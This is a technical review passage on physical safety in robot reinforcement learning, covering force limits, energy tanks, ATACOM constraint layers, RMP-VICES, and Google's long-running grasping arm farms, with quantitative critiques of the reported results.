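The task is to insert an industrial connector made by Harting, with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm and a final snap-in stage. A script handles the approach, the rough alignment and the steps after insertion. The policy handles only the fine insertion, where it controls just two sideways directions and the rotation about the connector's axis. Fixed settings control the downward push, so a random action cannot make the arm press down harder. The operator's hand controller has the same restriction.

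The researchers deliberately worsened the start positions by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 mm sideways and 10 degrees in rotation, plus a constant offset of 2 cm. The policy had nine seconds to finish and earned a reward only when a classifier, trained on 20 successful and 20 unsuccessful examples, detected success. A scripted reset returned the arm and connector to the start without anyone reaching in.

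Each learning method trained for three hours, and most started from 20 demonstrations. SHaRe-RL succeeded in all 20 test attempts and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for a skilled operator. The policy learned to align several axes at once, while people tended to align them one after another. HIL-SERL, which had to control all six directions without a script, succeeded in 65% of attempts. A policy that imitated the operator and used the same script as SHaRe-RL succeeded in 80%.

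Success here also depended on human input, falling to 45% without corrections during training and to 35% without demonstrations or corrections. A policy without camera images had a 10% success rate.

Each method had only two training runs, and 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The gap between SHaRe-RL and HIL-SERL comes mostly from the script and the smaller set of actions. None of the variants removed the force limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the limit prevented or whether learning depended on it.

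### Policies that choose the stiffness

A policy with *variable impedance* sets the arm's stiffness as well as its target. It can make the arm soft when the parts touch and stiff when something heavy blocks the way. Stiffness alone does not cap the force, so researchers also include force in the learning problem in some form.

He and Deng did this for simulated peg insertion. Three other groups worked on tasks that need longer contact. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, taught an arm to move through a maze by touch, without cameras, as a model for laying cables inside walls. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, trained a polishing robot. Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, had an arm wipe a whiteboard.

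| Study | What the policy chooses | How force enters learning | Force threshold | Where it trained | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Deng | Small pose corrections, one controller gain, speed of advance | Penalties near and above the limit | 6.5–9 N along the insertion axis | Simulation only | About 11% of attempts inserted the peg but broke the limit |
| Zhang and colleagues (SRL-VIC) | Displacement of up to 30 mm on two axes, two stiffnesses of 300–1,000 N/m | Penalty, end of the attempt, learned risk estimate | Below 40 N, exact value not given | Simulation, then tests on a real arm | None in 100 simulated tests after training |
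| Cramer and colleagues (CHEQ) | Change in pose, six stiffnesses, damping | Penalty and end of the attempt, reward for staying near 5 N | 25 N | Real arm | Five, counting all safety limits, in eight hours of training |
| Zhu and colleagues | Change in pose, stiffness, damping | Small reward for contact below 40 N | 40 N | Simulation, then tests on a real arm | None in the wiping test, with a peak of about 5 N |

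The violations cannot be compared across rows because the thresholds and tasks differ so much. For example, a policy that never exceeds 40 N could still exceed He and Deng's limit on every attempt.

#### A force limit as an instruction

In He and Deng's method, the policy receives each task's force limit as an input, but not the range to which fixed code clips its gain. The arm inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts but had a success rate of 85.8%, so most of its failures were breaches of the force limit.

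The policy responded to the limit, mainly by adjusting how fast it advanced. At 6.5 N, the tightest limit in training, it succeeded within the limit in 36.9% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for an otherwise identical policy that did not receive the limit. Averaged over all conditions, however, the two policies scored almost the same (85.8% and 82.4%), so the average alone would not have shown the effect of giving the policy the limit.

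At a limit of 5.5 N, the learned behaviour still inserted most pegs but exceeded the limit every time. Compliance with the force limit fell to 14.9% when friction was above the training range, and to 32.5% when the contact was 25% stiffer than in training. The gain stayed within its permitted range in all these conditions, but guaranteeing this does little to limit force. In calibration runs, moving from the lowest gain to the highest raised the 95th percentile of peak force by only 1.3 N.

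#### Predicting a violation

SRL-VIC adds a second network, a *safety critic*, that estimates the risk of each action before the arm takes it. If the risk exceeds 0.7, a separate recovery policy supplies a different action. To train both networks, the researchers first had the simulated arm make random moves towards the maze walls. Only 185 of the 40,018 recorded moves broke the force limit, so the critic began with few examples of violations.

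The critic learns a discounted risk

Q = c + (1 − c) · 0.65 · E[Q_next]

where c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation caused by the present action scores 1, and a certain violation one action later scores 0.65. With the threshold at 0.7, an accurate critic would not act on that later violation by itself. It therefore mostly guards against immediate danger, though a moving arm may need more notice than that.

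In training, combining variable stiffness with a critic gave the best balance of successes and violations. A version with a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m had the fewest violations but got stuck at the heavy balls that blocked the maze. On a real arm, the first policy completed the maze in four of five attempts. After retraining with noise added to the simulated sensor readings, it succeeded in all six. In a maze of a different shape, it failed to find the exit but stayed within the force limit. The critic receives force and torque readings but no positions, so it cannot memorise where the walls are.

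#### Starting from a conventional controller

CHEQ, the algorithm in the polishing study, mixes the policy's action with that of a conventional controller:

a = (1 − λ) · a_controller + λ · a_policy

The weight λ depends on how much a group of networks differ in their estimates of an action's value. Large differences suggest an unfamiliar situation, so the conventional controller gets more influence. On the real arm, λ ranged from 0.2 to 1.

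The policy polished well after 250,000 steps. Attempts lasted at most 150 steps, so there were at least 1,667 attempts, and the five failures make up at most 0.3% of them. That is a low failure rate for training on hardware, but λ was still only about 0.2, so the conventional controller supplied about four-fifths of each action. Cramer and colleagues found that longer training increased the policy's share without improving the polishing, and they state that the method offers no theoretical guarantee of safety.

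Here, an attempt fails and ends if the robot exceeds 25 N or 0.5 m/s, leaves the permitted positions or orientations, or touches the table. This rule detects excess force after it has occurred, and the 25 N limit is five times the normal polishing force. If the check runs at the policy's rate of 20 Hz, a tool moving at the permitted 0.5 m/s could travel 25 mm between checks.

Ending attempts early can also hinder learning. In simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same limits made little progress because its attempts ended before it got far along the workpiece. Without the limits, it learned to polish but violated them in more than 6,000 attempts. CHEQ violated them in 56, because the conventional controller could already steer the arm roughly where it needed to go.

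#### Collisions along the arm

These three methods deal mainly with contact at the tool, but Zhu and colleagues also protect against collisions by the rest of the arm. Their fixed controller compares the arm's momentum with the momentum that the motor torques should produce, and uses the difference to estimate the torque from outside contact. Once this estimate passes 1.5 N·m at a joint, the controller stops using torque to hold the arm's posture against the obstacle but continues to steer the tool.

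To test this, the researchers put an unfamiliar piece of black foam on the whiteboard. The policy moved the arm the wrong way, into a plastic bottle that one of them was holding. The bottle kept its shape with the collision response on, but buckled when the same policy ran without it. A force gauge in the same place measured roughly a third as much force with the response as without it. Training had included no such collisions, so the improvement came entirely from the fixed collision-response code.

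The threshold of 1.5 N·m corresponds to 5 N at a point 30 cm from the joint's axis, but 15 N at 10 cm. The researchers chose a low filter gain to stop the controller from jittering. Taken at face value, that gain means a sudden outside torque of 5 N·m would go undetected for about a quarter of a second.

They took their 40 N definition of unsafe contact from earlier work on variable impedance, and note that 40 N is the most force the Franka arm can apply. The SRL-VIC group then adopted the figure from them. Neither paper derives it from the force that would damage a workpiece or injure a person.

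### What an energy tank stores

Early in CHEQ's training on the real arm, λ jumped from step to step, the stiffness jumped with it, and the tool chattered. Cramer and colleagues reduced this by averaging the networks' disagreement over ten steps.

Sudden changes in stiffness also add energy. A spring with stiffness K stretched by x stores ½Kx². At 300 N/m and 30 mm, that is 0.135 joules. If the policy raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m while the spring is stretched, the stored energy becomes 0.45 joules. The motors can turn the extra 0.315 joules into unplanned motion, and repeated changes can add more.

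A *passive* controller cannot do this indefinitely, because it never gives out more energy than it started with plus what it has since received. An *energy tank* is one way to make a controller with variable stiffness passive. The tank is a running total, kept in software, of the joules that the controller may still put into the arm. The total falls when the controller's spring does work on the arm.

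*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025), from the SRL-VIC group, adds such a tank to the maze task. Once the tank is empty, fixed code blocks further increases in stiffness. The code also scales down the controller's torques if energy flows out of the tank faster than a set limit, since the controller could otherwise use all the energy in one burst.

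For the final tests, the tank started with 6 joules and the flow limit was 0.5 watts. A policy trained without energy constraints had finished the maze in every test where only the force limit applied, but it consistently broke the flow limit when that applied too. With the fixed layer switched on, no policy broke either energy limit, but one exceeded the 40 N force threshold twice.

That result is possible because power is force times speed. A limit of 0.5 watts allows 10 N at 50 mm/s and 100 N at 5 mm/s. An arm pressing on an immovable wall does no work, so the tank does not drain however hard the arm pushes.

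Impacts are a separate problem. If a moving arm with energy E hits a surface that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks at

F = √(2Ek)

With 0.1 joules, the peak force is 14 N on a surface that yields by 1 mm per newton, and 141 N on one a hundred times stiffer. In the previous section, a 3 kg mass moving at 50 mm/s reached 27 N on impact with less than 0.004 joules. A 6-joule tank holds 1,600 times that energy. A designer who wants to limit peak force through energy has to know the stiffness of the contact and restrict the energy of each impact, as systems for contact with people try to do.

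Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, provide measurements from a real arm. Their layer multiplies each command by a factor

γ ≤ min(P_max/p, E/(p · Δt))

with γ never above 1. Here p is the size of the power (the commanded force times the velocity), E is what remains in the tank and Δt is the time step. When the arm stands still, p is zero and the layer leaves the command unchanged. As published, the formula also counts energy flowing in either direction as spent, so the tank never refills. A long task can therefore leave the arm unable to push, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed budget can be too conservative.

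They compared two policies on a real maze, both with this layer. One adjusted the shape of a whole smooth trajectory, and the other chose a new velocity at each step. The trajectory policy succeeded in 89% of attempts, with a 95th-percentile contact force of 8.5 N. The velocity policy succeeded in 60%, with a 95th-percentile force of 11.2 N. Both policies had the same energy tank, so the energy limit cannot explain the difference in force.

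The measured power still exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time for the smoother policy and 3.1% for the other. A likely reason is that the layer calculates power from the commanded force, while the evaluation used the force at the wrist. The paper's conclusion that the tank reliably enforces the power budget is too strong, given how often the arm exceeded it.

### Three violations in 320 attempts

Constrained reinforcement learning can limit a policy's average rate of force violations, for example to one per 100 attempts. A policy at this limit would average about three violations in 320 attempts. If violations are independent, it has a 4% chance of none and a similar chance of seven or more, and it meets the constraint in both cases.

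An engineer needs about 300 attempts without a violation to be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 1%. SRL-VIC's 100 simulated tests without a violation are too few to show this, and so are its handful of tests on the real arm. CHEQ did better, with at most about one failure per 330 attempts, even counting the early part of training, but this result applies to one workpiece and one set of starting conditions.

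The average also does not show how severe each violation was. SRL-VIC's cost is 1 for any force above the threshold, so with a 40 N threshold, a contact of 41 N would count the same as one of 400 N. Measuring the cost in newtons above the threshold would distinguish them.

A fixed safety layer applies the same limit in all 320 attempts, including the first, and needs no examples of violations. It relies on correct code and, in SHaRe-RL's case, a correct force reading. It limits the commanded force but not the force of impacts.

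The disadvantage is that the layer, like SERL's clip, can block force that the task needs, and then all 320 attempts fail, whatever the policy learns. The operators who ran out of time with HIL-SERL's limits had a milder form of this problem. Energy limits can have the same effect. After training with both an 8-joule budget and a 0.7-watt limit, Zhang and colleagues' policies completed the maze in 62% of tests on average, with large differences between training runs.

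A failed attempt usually does less harm than a bent connector pin, and it is easier to notice, which favours a fixed limit somewhat above the highest force the task needs. SHaRe-RL divides the task into scripted steps, which could also allow a higher limit for a final snap-in step than for the search for the socket.

The policy should also train with the layer in place or under matching constraints. Otherwise, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the same action can have different results depending on how the layer changes it. In their tests, the policy trained with the tightest energy budget, 4 joules, used the least energy once the layer was active.

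A layer of fixed code that limits the gain can also hide what the policy has learned. He and Deng separately recorded the gain the policy output, the gain the controller applied and the resulting force. The policy continued to output a gain of around 1,550 even when the permitted range lay above or below that value, and in those cases the fixed code changed the gain during most of the contact. An engineer who looked only at the applied gain could have concluded that the policy had learned to stay within the range, and might then have removed the code that enforced it.

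## ATACOM: restricting exploration to motions that avoid collisions

The force limits in the previous two sections mostly concern the tool at the end of the arm, so they do little to stop the arm's elbow from hitting a shelf. ATACOM, a method from Puze Liu, Davide Tateo, Jan Peters and colleagues in Darmstadt, uses fixed code to convert each of the policy's actions, including the random ones early in training, into a motion that stays within a list of limits on the arm's position.

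ATACOM stands for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold. The constraint manifold is the surface of all states that satisfy the limits, and a tangent is a direction that runs along it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an account by the method's inventors, compares moving along this surface to a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is tangent to it.

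### One wall at x = 1

Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, construct the permitted motions in a few steps, which a single wall is enough to illustrate. Suppose a tool moves along a line and there is a wall at x = 1 metre. The designer writes the limit as an inequality, x − 1 ≤ 0. ATACOM turns it into an equality by adding a *slack variable* μ, a number kept in software that represents the remaining room:

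c = x − 1 + μ²/2 = 0

μ is 1 at x = 0.5, 0.2 at x = 0.98, and 0 at the wall. Since μ² is never negative, x cannot exceed 1 as long as c stays at zero.

For c to stay at zero, its rate of change must also be zero:

ċ = ẋ + μ·μ̇ = 0

The velocities (ẋ, μ̇) must therefore be proportional to (−μ, 1). The policy chooses only a multiplier a, and the code sets ẋ = −μ·a and μ̇ = a. With a = −1, the tool approaches the wall at 1 m/s from x = 0.5 and at 0.2 m/s from x = 0.98. At the wall, μ is 0, so x does not move, whatever multiplier an untrained policy outputs. If the tool can also move sideways without a limit, the policy keeps full control of that direction and can slide the tool along the wall.

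This is exact only for continuous motion. A real controller holds each command for a short time Δt, which in this example adds Δt²/2 to c at every step. At 50 commands a second, the error grows by 0.2 mm per step and reaches 10 mm after one second; at 100, it reaches 5 mm. ATACOM therefore adds a correction, proportional to c, that pulls c back towards zero. With a correction strength of 10 per second, the error at 50 commands a second would settle at about 1 mm. According to Robohub, the violation can be made very small but not zero, so a designer should place the wall in the software slightly in front of the real one.

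For any number of limits, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give the command as

command = −J†ψ − λJ†c + B·u

Here u is the policy's action, and the columns of B are the permitted directions. The matrix J describes how commands change the limits, and its pseudoinverse J† gives the smallest command that produces a required change. The term ψ is the rate at which the arm would approach its limits without any command, for example because a person is walking towards it. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. The learning algorithm stores u rather than the altered command, so the policy learns what its actions do with the layer in place.

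### How the arm slows near a limit

The squared slack has a flaw. Both μ = 0.2 and μ = −0.2 correspond to x = 0.98, but the same action moves the tool towards the wall in one case and away from it in the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) revised the method, partly to improve its numerical stability and the structure of the safe action space. In the 2024 version, the slack is simply the remaining distance, c = x − 1 + μ, and μ changes at a rate proportional to

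α = e^(βμ) − 1

The fraction of the policy's action that reaches the tool is then α/√(1 + α²). With β = 10, this is 86% at 10 cm from the wall and 10% at 1 cm. With β = 2, it is 22% and 2% at the same distances, so a low β keeps a wide margin but makes the arm sluggish.

Liu and colleagues tested several values of β on a simulated point that had to get around a circular obstacle. The point never hit the obstacle during training, but with the most cautious setting it failed to reach the target in time. High values of β improved learning but need a faster controller, because the permitted directions change more abruptly.

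The slowdown applies equally to motion away from the wall, where it serves no purpose. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this unnecessary slowdown by ignoring a limit when an action would not bring the robot closer to it. This sped up learning in simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 training runs per method. Violations stayed close to zero overall but were more frequent in the first stage of training, when the looser rule let the robot move more. Those early violations would be a problem on hardware, and the change has not yet been tested on a physical arm.

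### Joint limits, obstacles and moving people

Any limit will do if it is a smooth function of the robot's state. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, publish the formulas for a Franka arm. For a joint with angle q, they use

((q − q_mid)/q_half)² − 1 ≤ 0

where q_mid is the middle of the joint's travel and q_half is half its range. One inequality covers both ends. For collisions, they cover critical parts of the arm with imaginary spheres and require each sphere to stay inside the workspace and outside a box drawn around each obstacle. This protects more than LeRobot's workspace box, which restricts only the tool.

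Boxes approximate the shapes of people and shelves poorly, so the 2022 work used a learned *signed distance function* for them. This function gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest point on the object's surface, with negative values inside the object.

The robot cannot control how a person moves, so ATACOM includes that motion in ψ. If someone approaches at 0.5 m/s and β is 4, the arm retreats at only 12 mm/s when 50 cm of margin remains, and at 477 mm/s when 5 cm remains. An optional rule called drift clipping ignores a person's motion away from the arm, which would otherwise make the arm follow them.

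The arm's controller needs the person's speed as an input. In simulation, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of including obstacle speed, using a hand-written policy that steered a point robot past ten circling obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 attempts in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles assumed to be still |
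|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with perfect information, the robot failed in 13% of attempts against the fastest obstacles because it could not always move fast enough to avoid them. ATACOM reacts to where a person is heading now, whereas some shields predict everywhere the person could reach before the robot stops.

### Results on TIAGo++ and in air hockey

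The 2021 experiments took place entirely in simulation, with a perfect model of the robot. Later tests used two real robots. One of them, TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms, had to reach into a shelf in one task and keep a cup upright while sharing its workspace with a person in another. Liu and colleagues report that, with ATACOM, the robot reached its target inside the shelf and avoided colliding with the person. The policies had finished training before they ran on the robot, so these tests provide little evidence about exploration on hardware.

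The air-hockey experiment is better evidence because the policy kept learning on the physical arm, a seven-joint KUKA that hits a puck at the opposite goal. The policy outputs joint velocities 50 times a second, and a torque controller follows them at 1,000 times a second. Liu and colleagues imposed 21 limits: 14 on the joints, five on the mallet's position, and two on the height of links further up the arm, so that those links stay off the table.

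The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones. Small errors in the arm's tracking and the puck's motion spoiled its aim. Before adjusting the policy, the researchers collected 100 real attempts to retrain the network that estimates future reward, because the estimates from simulation would have quickly ruined the policy. Performance still fell at first, and after 500 attempts it was worse than at the start.

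The 3,000 attempts took about 24 hours, with a second robot returning the puck each time. By the end, the policy succeeded in 71 of 100 evaluation attempts, while a conventional planning program succeeded in 30%. The planner hit harder, at 1.23 m/s against 0.97 m/s, but did not adapt to uneven airflow that pushed the puck sideways on one side of the table.

The largest violation measured in the evaluations was close to zero, but these took place only every 500 attempts, and the figure doesn't cover the training attempts in between. In simulation, with an accurate model of the arm's speed, 0.1% of training episodes broke at least one limit, mainly because of the 50 Hz control rate and tracking errors. If real training broke limits as often, about three of the 3,000 attempts would include a violation. Liu and colleagues describe the method as ensuring safety at every time step, which is a stronger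 claim than their simulation supports, though the violations may have been tiny.

None of the 21 limits concerns force. ATACOM can keep the mallet at the right height, but it does not cap how hard the mallet hits the puck or presses on the table. To use ATACOM for connector insertion, a designer would have to leave the socket off the list of obstacles and limit the force there with something like SERL's clip.

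### The same layer on policies trained by imitation

ATACOM does not depend on how the policy was trained. Tölle and colleagues applied it to the commands from π0 and Octo, two large general-purpose policies trained by copying demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. On a real Franka arm, π0 had to pick up fruit and balls and place them in a box. It issued commands at 15 Hz, and ATACOM adjusted them at 60 Hz.

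Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, although all the demonstrations had been safe. With it, every attempt stayed within the limits, and successful attempts took 25 seconds on average instead of 23. The layer slightly lowered the success rate when there were several obstacles but raised it in the easiest task, where avoiding the table left the gripper better aligned with the fruit.

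Tölle and colleagues added the layer without retraining the policy. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActSafeGuard* that correcting actions only at run time creates a mismatch between training and execution. Their layer is therefore part of the policy during training too, and it scales unsafe actions back to the permitted range. It is designed for flow-matching policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. They report that 100% of steps satisfied the limits, with task success as high as before or higher.

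### Conditions behind the guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that an arm that starts within its limits stays within them, and that an arm slightly outside them returns. They assume that the limits and the robot's dynamics are known, and that a permitted motion always exists.

**Known geometry.** The layer can only avoid what is on its list. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the coverage of such methods as "strictly bounded by the accuracy of the modeled rules". In the Franka tests, the researchers drew the obstacle boxes by hand on images from several depth cameras.

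The formulas can also introduce errors. Tölle and colleagues measure clearance from the point on each sphere that faces the *centre* of the obstacle's box, which isn't always the point nearest the box. For example, a box might be 100 cm long and 10 cm thick, with the centre of a 10 cm radius sphere 45 cm along from the middle of the box and 12 cm out from its midline. The sphere overlaps the box by 3 cm, but the published formula gives a clearance of 4.4 cm. A guarantee about the calculated clearance would therefore still hold while the arm was touching the box. The error is smaller for compact obstacles.

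An extension called D-ATACOM instead learns the limits from data. The robot must break some limits to learn them, which is acceptable in simulation but rarely on hardware.

ATACOM computes how the arm should move and relies on another controller to track that motion accurately. In simulated air hockey, Liu and colleagues set ATACOM's value for the arm's top speed to between 50% and 150% of the true value. Overestimates generally led to more constraint violations, because ATACOM commanded evasive motions that the arm could not perform. Underestimates were safer but produced slower shots.

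If the error is bounded, the violation is bounded too. For a simple wall, the violation is at most the maximum unmodelled velocity divided by λ. In continuous time, an arm that deviates from its commanded velocity by up to 20 mm/s, with λ at 10 per second, would cross the wall by at most 2 mm.

If the policy commands accelerations, the limit must also account for momentum, because the arm needs room to brake before it reaches the wall. The limit becomes x − 1 + K·ẋ ≤ 0, which ties the permitted speed to the remaining distance. With K at 0.5 seconds, the tool may approach at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away. At that speed, it has to slow down at 0.4 m/s² to stay within the limit, and the guarantee fails if the motors cannot brake that hard.

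**Limits that do not conflict.** The number of limits that the robot reaches at once must not exceed the number of motions it can control. For example, suppose a tool that moves along a line is pressed against a wall while a person approaches from the other side at 0.5 m/s and has reached the minimum distance. To respect both limits, the tool would have to stay still and also retreat at 0.5 m/s. ATACOM's formula returns a least-squares compromise, so the tool moves into the wall at 0.25 m/s and the gap to the person still shrinks at 0.25 m/s.

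A common alternative, the *control barrier function*, usually uses an optimisation to find the nearest action that satisfies the limits, and in this situation the optimisation finds none. Liu and colleagues count ATACOM's compromise as an advantage, but near a person a failed optimisation may be preferable because it can trigger a stop. A designer using ATACOM should at least check that the compromise satisfies the limits before sending it to the arm.

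ATACOM checks the current step and does not plan ahead, so the robot can also enter such a trap through a series of safe steps. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator until the group has surrounded it.

### RMP-VICES: avoidance without a guarantee

*RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris, 2021) covers tasks in which the arm has to push on things. In its method, RMP-VICES, the policy chooses a target and stiffness for the end effector, as in the variable-impedance systems of the previous section. The controller blends the policy's output with preset behaviours for avoiding collisions and joint limits to produce one set of joint accelerations.

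Each behaviour has a weight, which for collisions is the square of the approach speed divided by the fourth power of the distance. Halving the distance makes the weight 16 times as large, and it drops to zero when the arm moves away. The behaviour damps the arm's approach without pushing the arm back, which makes the arm less likely to get stuck between competing forces.

Blending also means that collision avoidance is not guaranteed. In a weighted average where avoidance has a weight of 9 and the policy a weight of 1, the policy still contributes a tenth of the result, so a strong enough command from it can carry the arm into the obstacle. ATACOM instead shrinks the permitted motion towards a wall to zero as the arm approaches.

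Shaw and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint Kinova arm with and without the preset behaviours. During training, the behaviours reduced collisions by 40% in door opening and 55% in block pushing, and reduced joint-limit violations by more than 90% in all three tasks. They then tested the policies with two spheres, which had not been present in training, placed at random in the arm's way. Each attempt ended at the first collision or joint-limit violation.

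| Task, 100 attempts each | Collisions without / with preset behaviours | Joint-limit violations without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path through four points | 56 / 25 | 44 / 22 |
| Opening a door | 61 / 5 | 36 / 11 |
| Pushing a block | 93 / 19 | 0 / 0 |

Adding the preset behaviours reduced the number of path-following attempts that ended in a violation from 100 out of 100 to 47. This is a large improvement, but nobody should run the arm unattended at that rate. The comparison favours RMP-VICES in one respect, because its controller received the exact positions and shapes of the new spheres and the plain policy did not.

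The safety measures reduced performance somewhat, most clearly in door opening, where the average reward fell from 1,703 to 1,051. The plain policy had learned to open the door with the elbow pointing straight up. The preset behaviours resisted that pose, so the arm first had to lower its elbow. Shaw and colleagues list the laborious tuning of the weights and the lack of a safety guarantee as main drawbacks. They did not test the method on a real arm.

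## Google's arm farms and reset-free training: learning without constant supervision

Most of the robots described so far learned within hours, usually with someone close enough to put objects back or stop the arm. Between 2016 and 2021, Google researchers described three systems in which groups of arms practised over months, sometimes unattended. Without an operator, protection has to come from the equipment, the software and the choice of task, and the arms need a way to start each new attempt without help.

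### Three arm farms

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, taught arms to pick objects out of a bin. A neural network used camera images to estimate how likely a motion was to end in a successful grasp. Software scored batches of 64 candidate motions, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers interpret this as a simplified form of reinforcement learning. The network learned from the arms' successes and failures, but it did not account for the effects of intermediate moves.

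*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used full reinforcement learning for the same job. An attempt earned 1 point if it ended with an object in the raised gripper, and lost 0.05 points for each step before that. Because this reward covers the whole attempt, the policy learned preparatory moves, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained one policy for 12 tasks, including lifting a carrot and placing food on a chosen section of a plate.

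| | 2016 system | QT-Opt | MT-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 6 to 14 at a time | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Attempts | Over 800,000 | 580,000, plus 28,000 for fine-tuning | Nearly 800,000 |
| Period | Two months | Four months | 16 months |
| Success after training | 80% on unfamiliar objects | 96% on unfamiliar objects | 89% for lifting any object, 58% on average over 12 tasks |

The periods in the table overstate how long the arms ran. In MT-Opt, an attempt took about 25 seconds including the reset, so seven arms could make about 23,000 attempts a day. At that rate, 800,000 attempts take 35 days. The 16 months included a pause for the pandemic and a move to another laboratory, but the paper does not account for the rest.

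Kalashnikov and colleagues report about 800 robot hours for QT-Opt. If this is the total for all seven arms, each arm ran for only about 114 hours in four months and took just five seconds per attempt. That seems fast compared with MT-Opt's 25 seconds, so the figure may instead be the hours the whole group ran. Even then, the arms were collecting data for less than a third of the four months. The experiments are good evidence that arms can make hundreds of thousands of attempts, but weaker evidence that they can run for months without attention.

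### Bins, motion limits and staff

Much of the protection came from the task. The arms picked up small household and office objects, and a failed grasp usually dropped something a short way into a bin. In the 2016 system, the gripper always approached from above, and its fingers could yield a little. The bins had sloped sides so that objects would not get wedged in the corners. After a successful grasp, the arm dropped the object back into the bin, ready for the next attempt. Comparing images from before and after the drop showed whether the arm had been holding anything.

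Levine and colleagues also set a workspace box by moving the arm to each corner of the permitted region and recording the coordinates. The software discarded any candidate motion that would take the gripper outside the box or turn it by more than 180 degrees. This limit did not depend on what the network had learned, which mattered because about half the attempts used random motions. But it applied only to the gripper's final pose, and like LeRobot's boxes, it was only as accurate as the recorded corners.

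Another rule raised the gripper by 4 to 10 cm when the network predicted that closing it on the spot was less than half as likely to succeed as moving it elsewhere first. The extra height made the gripper less likely to hit other objects on the way. Unlike the box, this rule depended on the network's predictions, so it was least reliable early in training.

QT-Opt had hard workspace bounds too, to stop the arms from colliding with their surroundings. These bounds reduced performance somewhat, because small round objects in tests sometimes rolled into corners of the bin that the gripper was not allowed to reach. This seems a reasonable trade-off for an unattended arm, because a missed grasp does less harm than repeated contact with the bin wall. The bounds also remained necessary late in training, when the arms still chose a random action 20% of the time to gather varied data.

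In QT-Opt and MT-Opt, training began with simple scripts that lowered the gripper, closed it and lifted. The scripts succeeded in only 10% to 30% of attempts, but a random policy would have succeeded too rarely to learn from. The scripts probably also prevented many pointless arm movements.

MT-Opt added a mechanical reset. A motorised hinge joined two bins. After an attempt, the mechanism could shuffle their contents and tip everything back into the starting bin, so the arm didn't have to retrieve every stray object itself. The MT-Opt paper describes no workspace bounds.

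None of the three papers describes a force or torque threshold that would stop an arm, or a scripted way for an arm to free itself from a jam. The manufacturer's protective functions may have been active, but the papers do not mention them. They also give no counts of collisions, emergency stops or broken parts, although Levine and colleagues show photographs of unevenly worn gripper fingers. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the safeguards acted or how much damage they prevented.

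People remained involved throughout. In QT-Opt, staff replaced the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. If a hardware fault stopped an arm while no operator was present, data collection could be delayed for hours. Kalashnikov and colleagues therefore tied the number of training updates to the number of new attempts so that the network would not keep training on too little fresh data, but this did not protect the arm. All three papers thank people for operating or maintaining the robots, but none reports how many hours this took or whether anyone was on call overnight.

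### Why a reset is a safety matter

If an object falls out of reach, the arm can keep moving but has nothing left to learn from. If an object jams, the arm may push against it repeatedly. In one QT-Opt test, a small black lock got stuck in a corner of the bin, and the policy failed to grasp it several times in a row. Workspace bounds or a force limit can make such attempts harmless, but they don't free the lock.

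Manual resets, such as the 500 or so in HIL-SERL's Jenga training, create a different risk because someone has to reach into the arm's working area. Automating the reset removes that risk, but it also takes away a regular chance for a person to notice a loose screw or a cracked part, so an unattended system needs some other form of inspection.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) points out that waiting for a person is often the bottleneck in robot learning, because data collection stops until the person arrives. It also notes that researchers normally prevent breakages by writing rules about what the robot must avoid, and that more complex tasks need more rules. Reset-free methods try to have the robot learn some of what to avoid by itself.

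### A second policy that undoes the first

Forward-backward training uses one policy to perform the task and another to return the objects to where they started. Each policy has its own reward, so the robot also learns during the return.

SERL's object relocation is a simple example. The forward policy picks up an object from the right-hand bin and places it in the left-hand one, and the backward policy returns it. The working area measures 20 by 30 cm, and the policies receive images of it from one camera on the wrist and another at the side. An image classifier for each direction detects whether the move succeeded. Between attempts, the gripper returns to a position above the centre of a bin.

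After 105 minutes of training, the robot's success rate was 1.7 times that of a policy that imitated 100 expert demonstrations. The task policy and the return policy send their commands through the same controller, so SERL's clip on the controller's target also limits how hard the arm pushes during the return.

The walls of the bins reduce the need for manual resets by keeping a dropped object where one of the two policies can practise on it. If the object landed on the table between the bins, neither policy would have learned how to fetch it. Luo and colleagues do not report how often someone had to put the object back, and they caution that the method may not suit every task.

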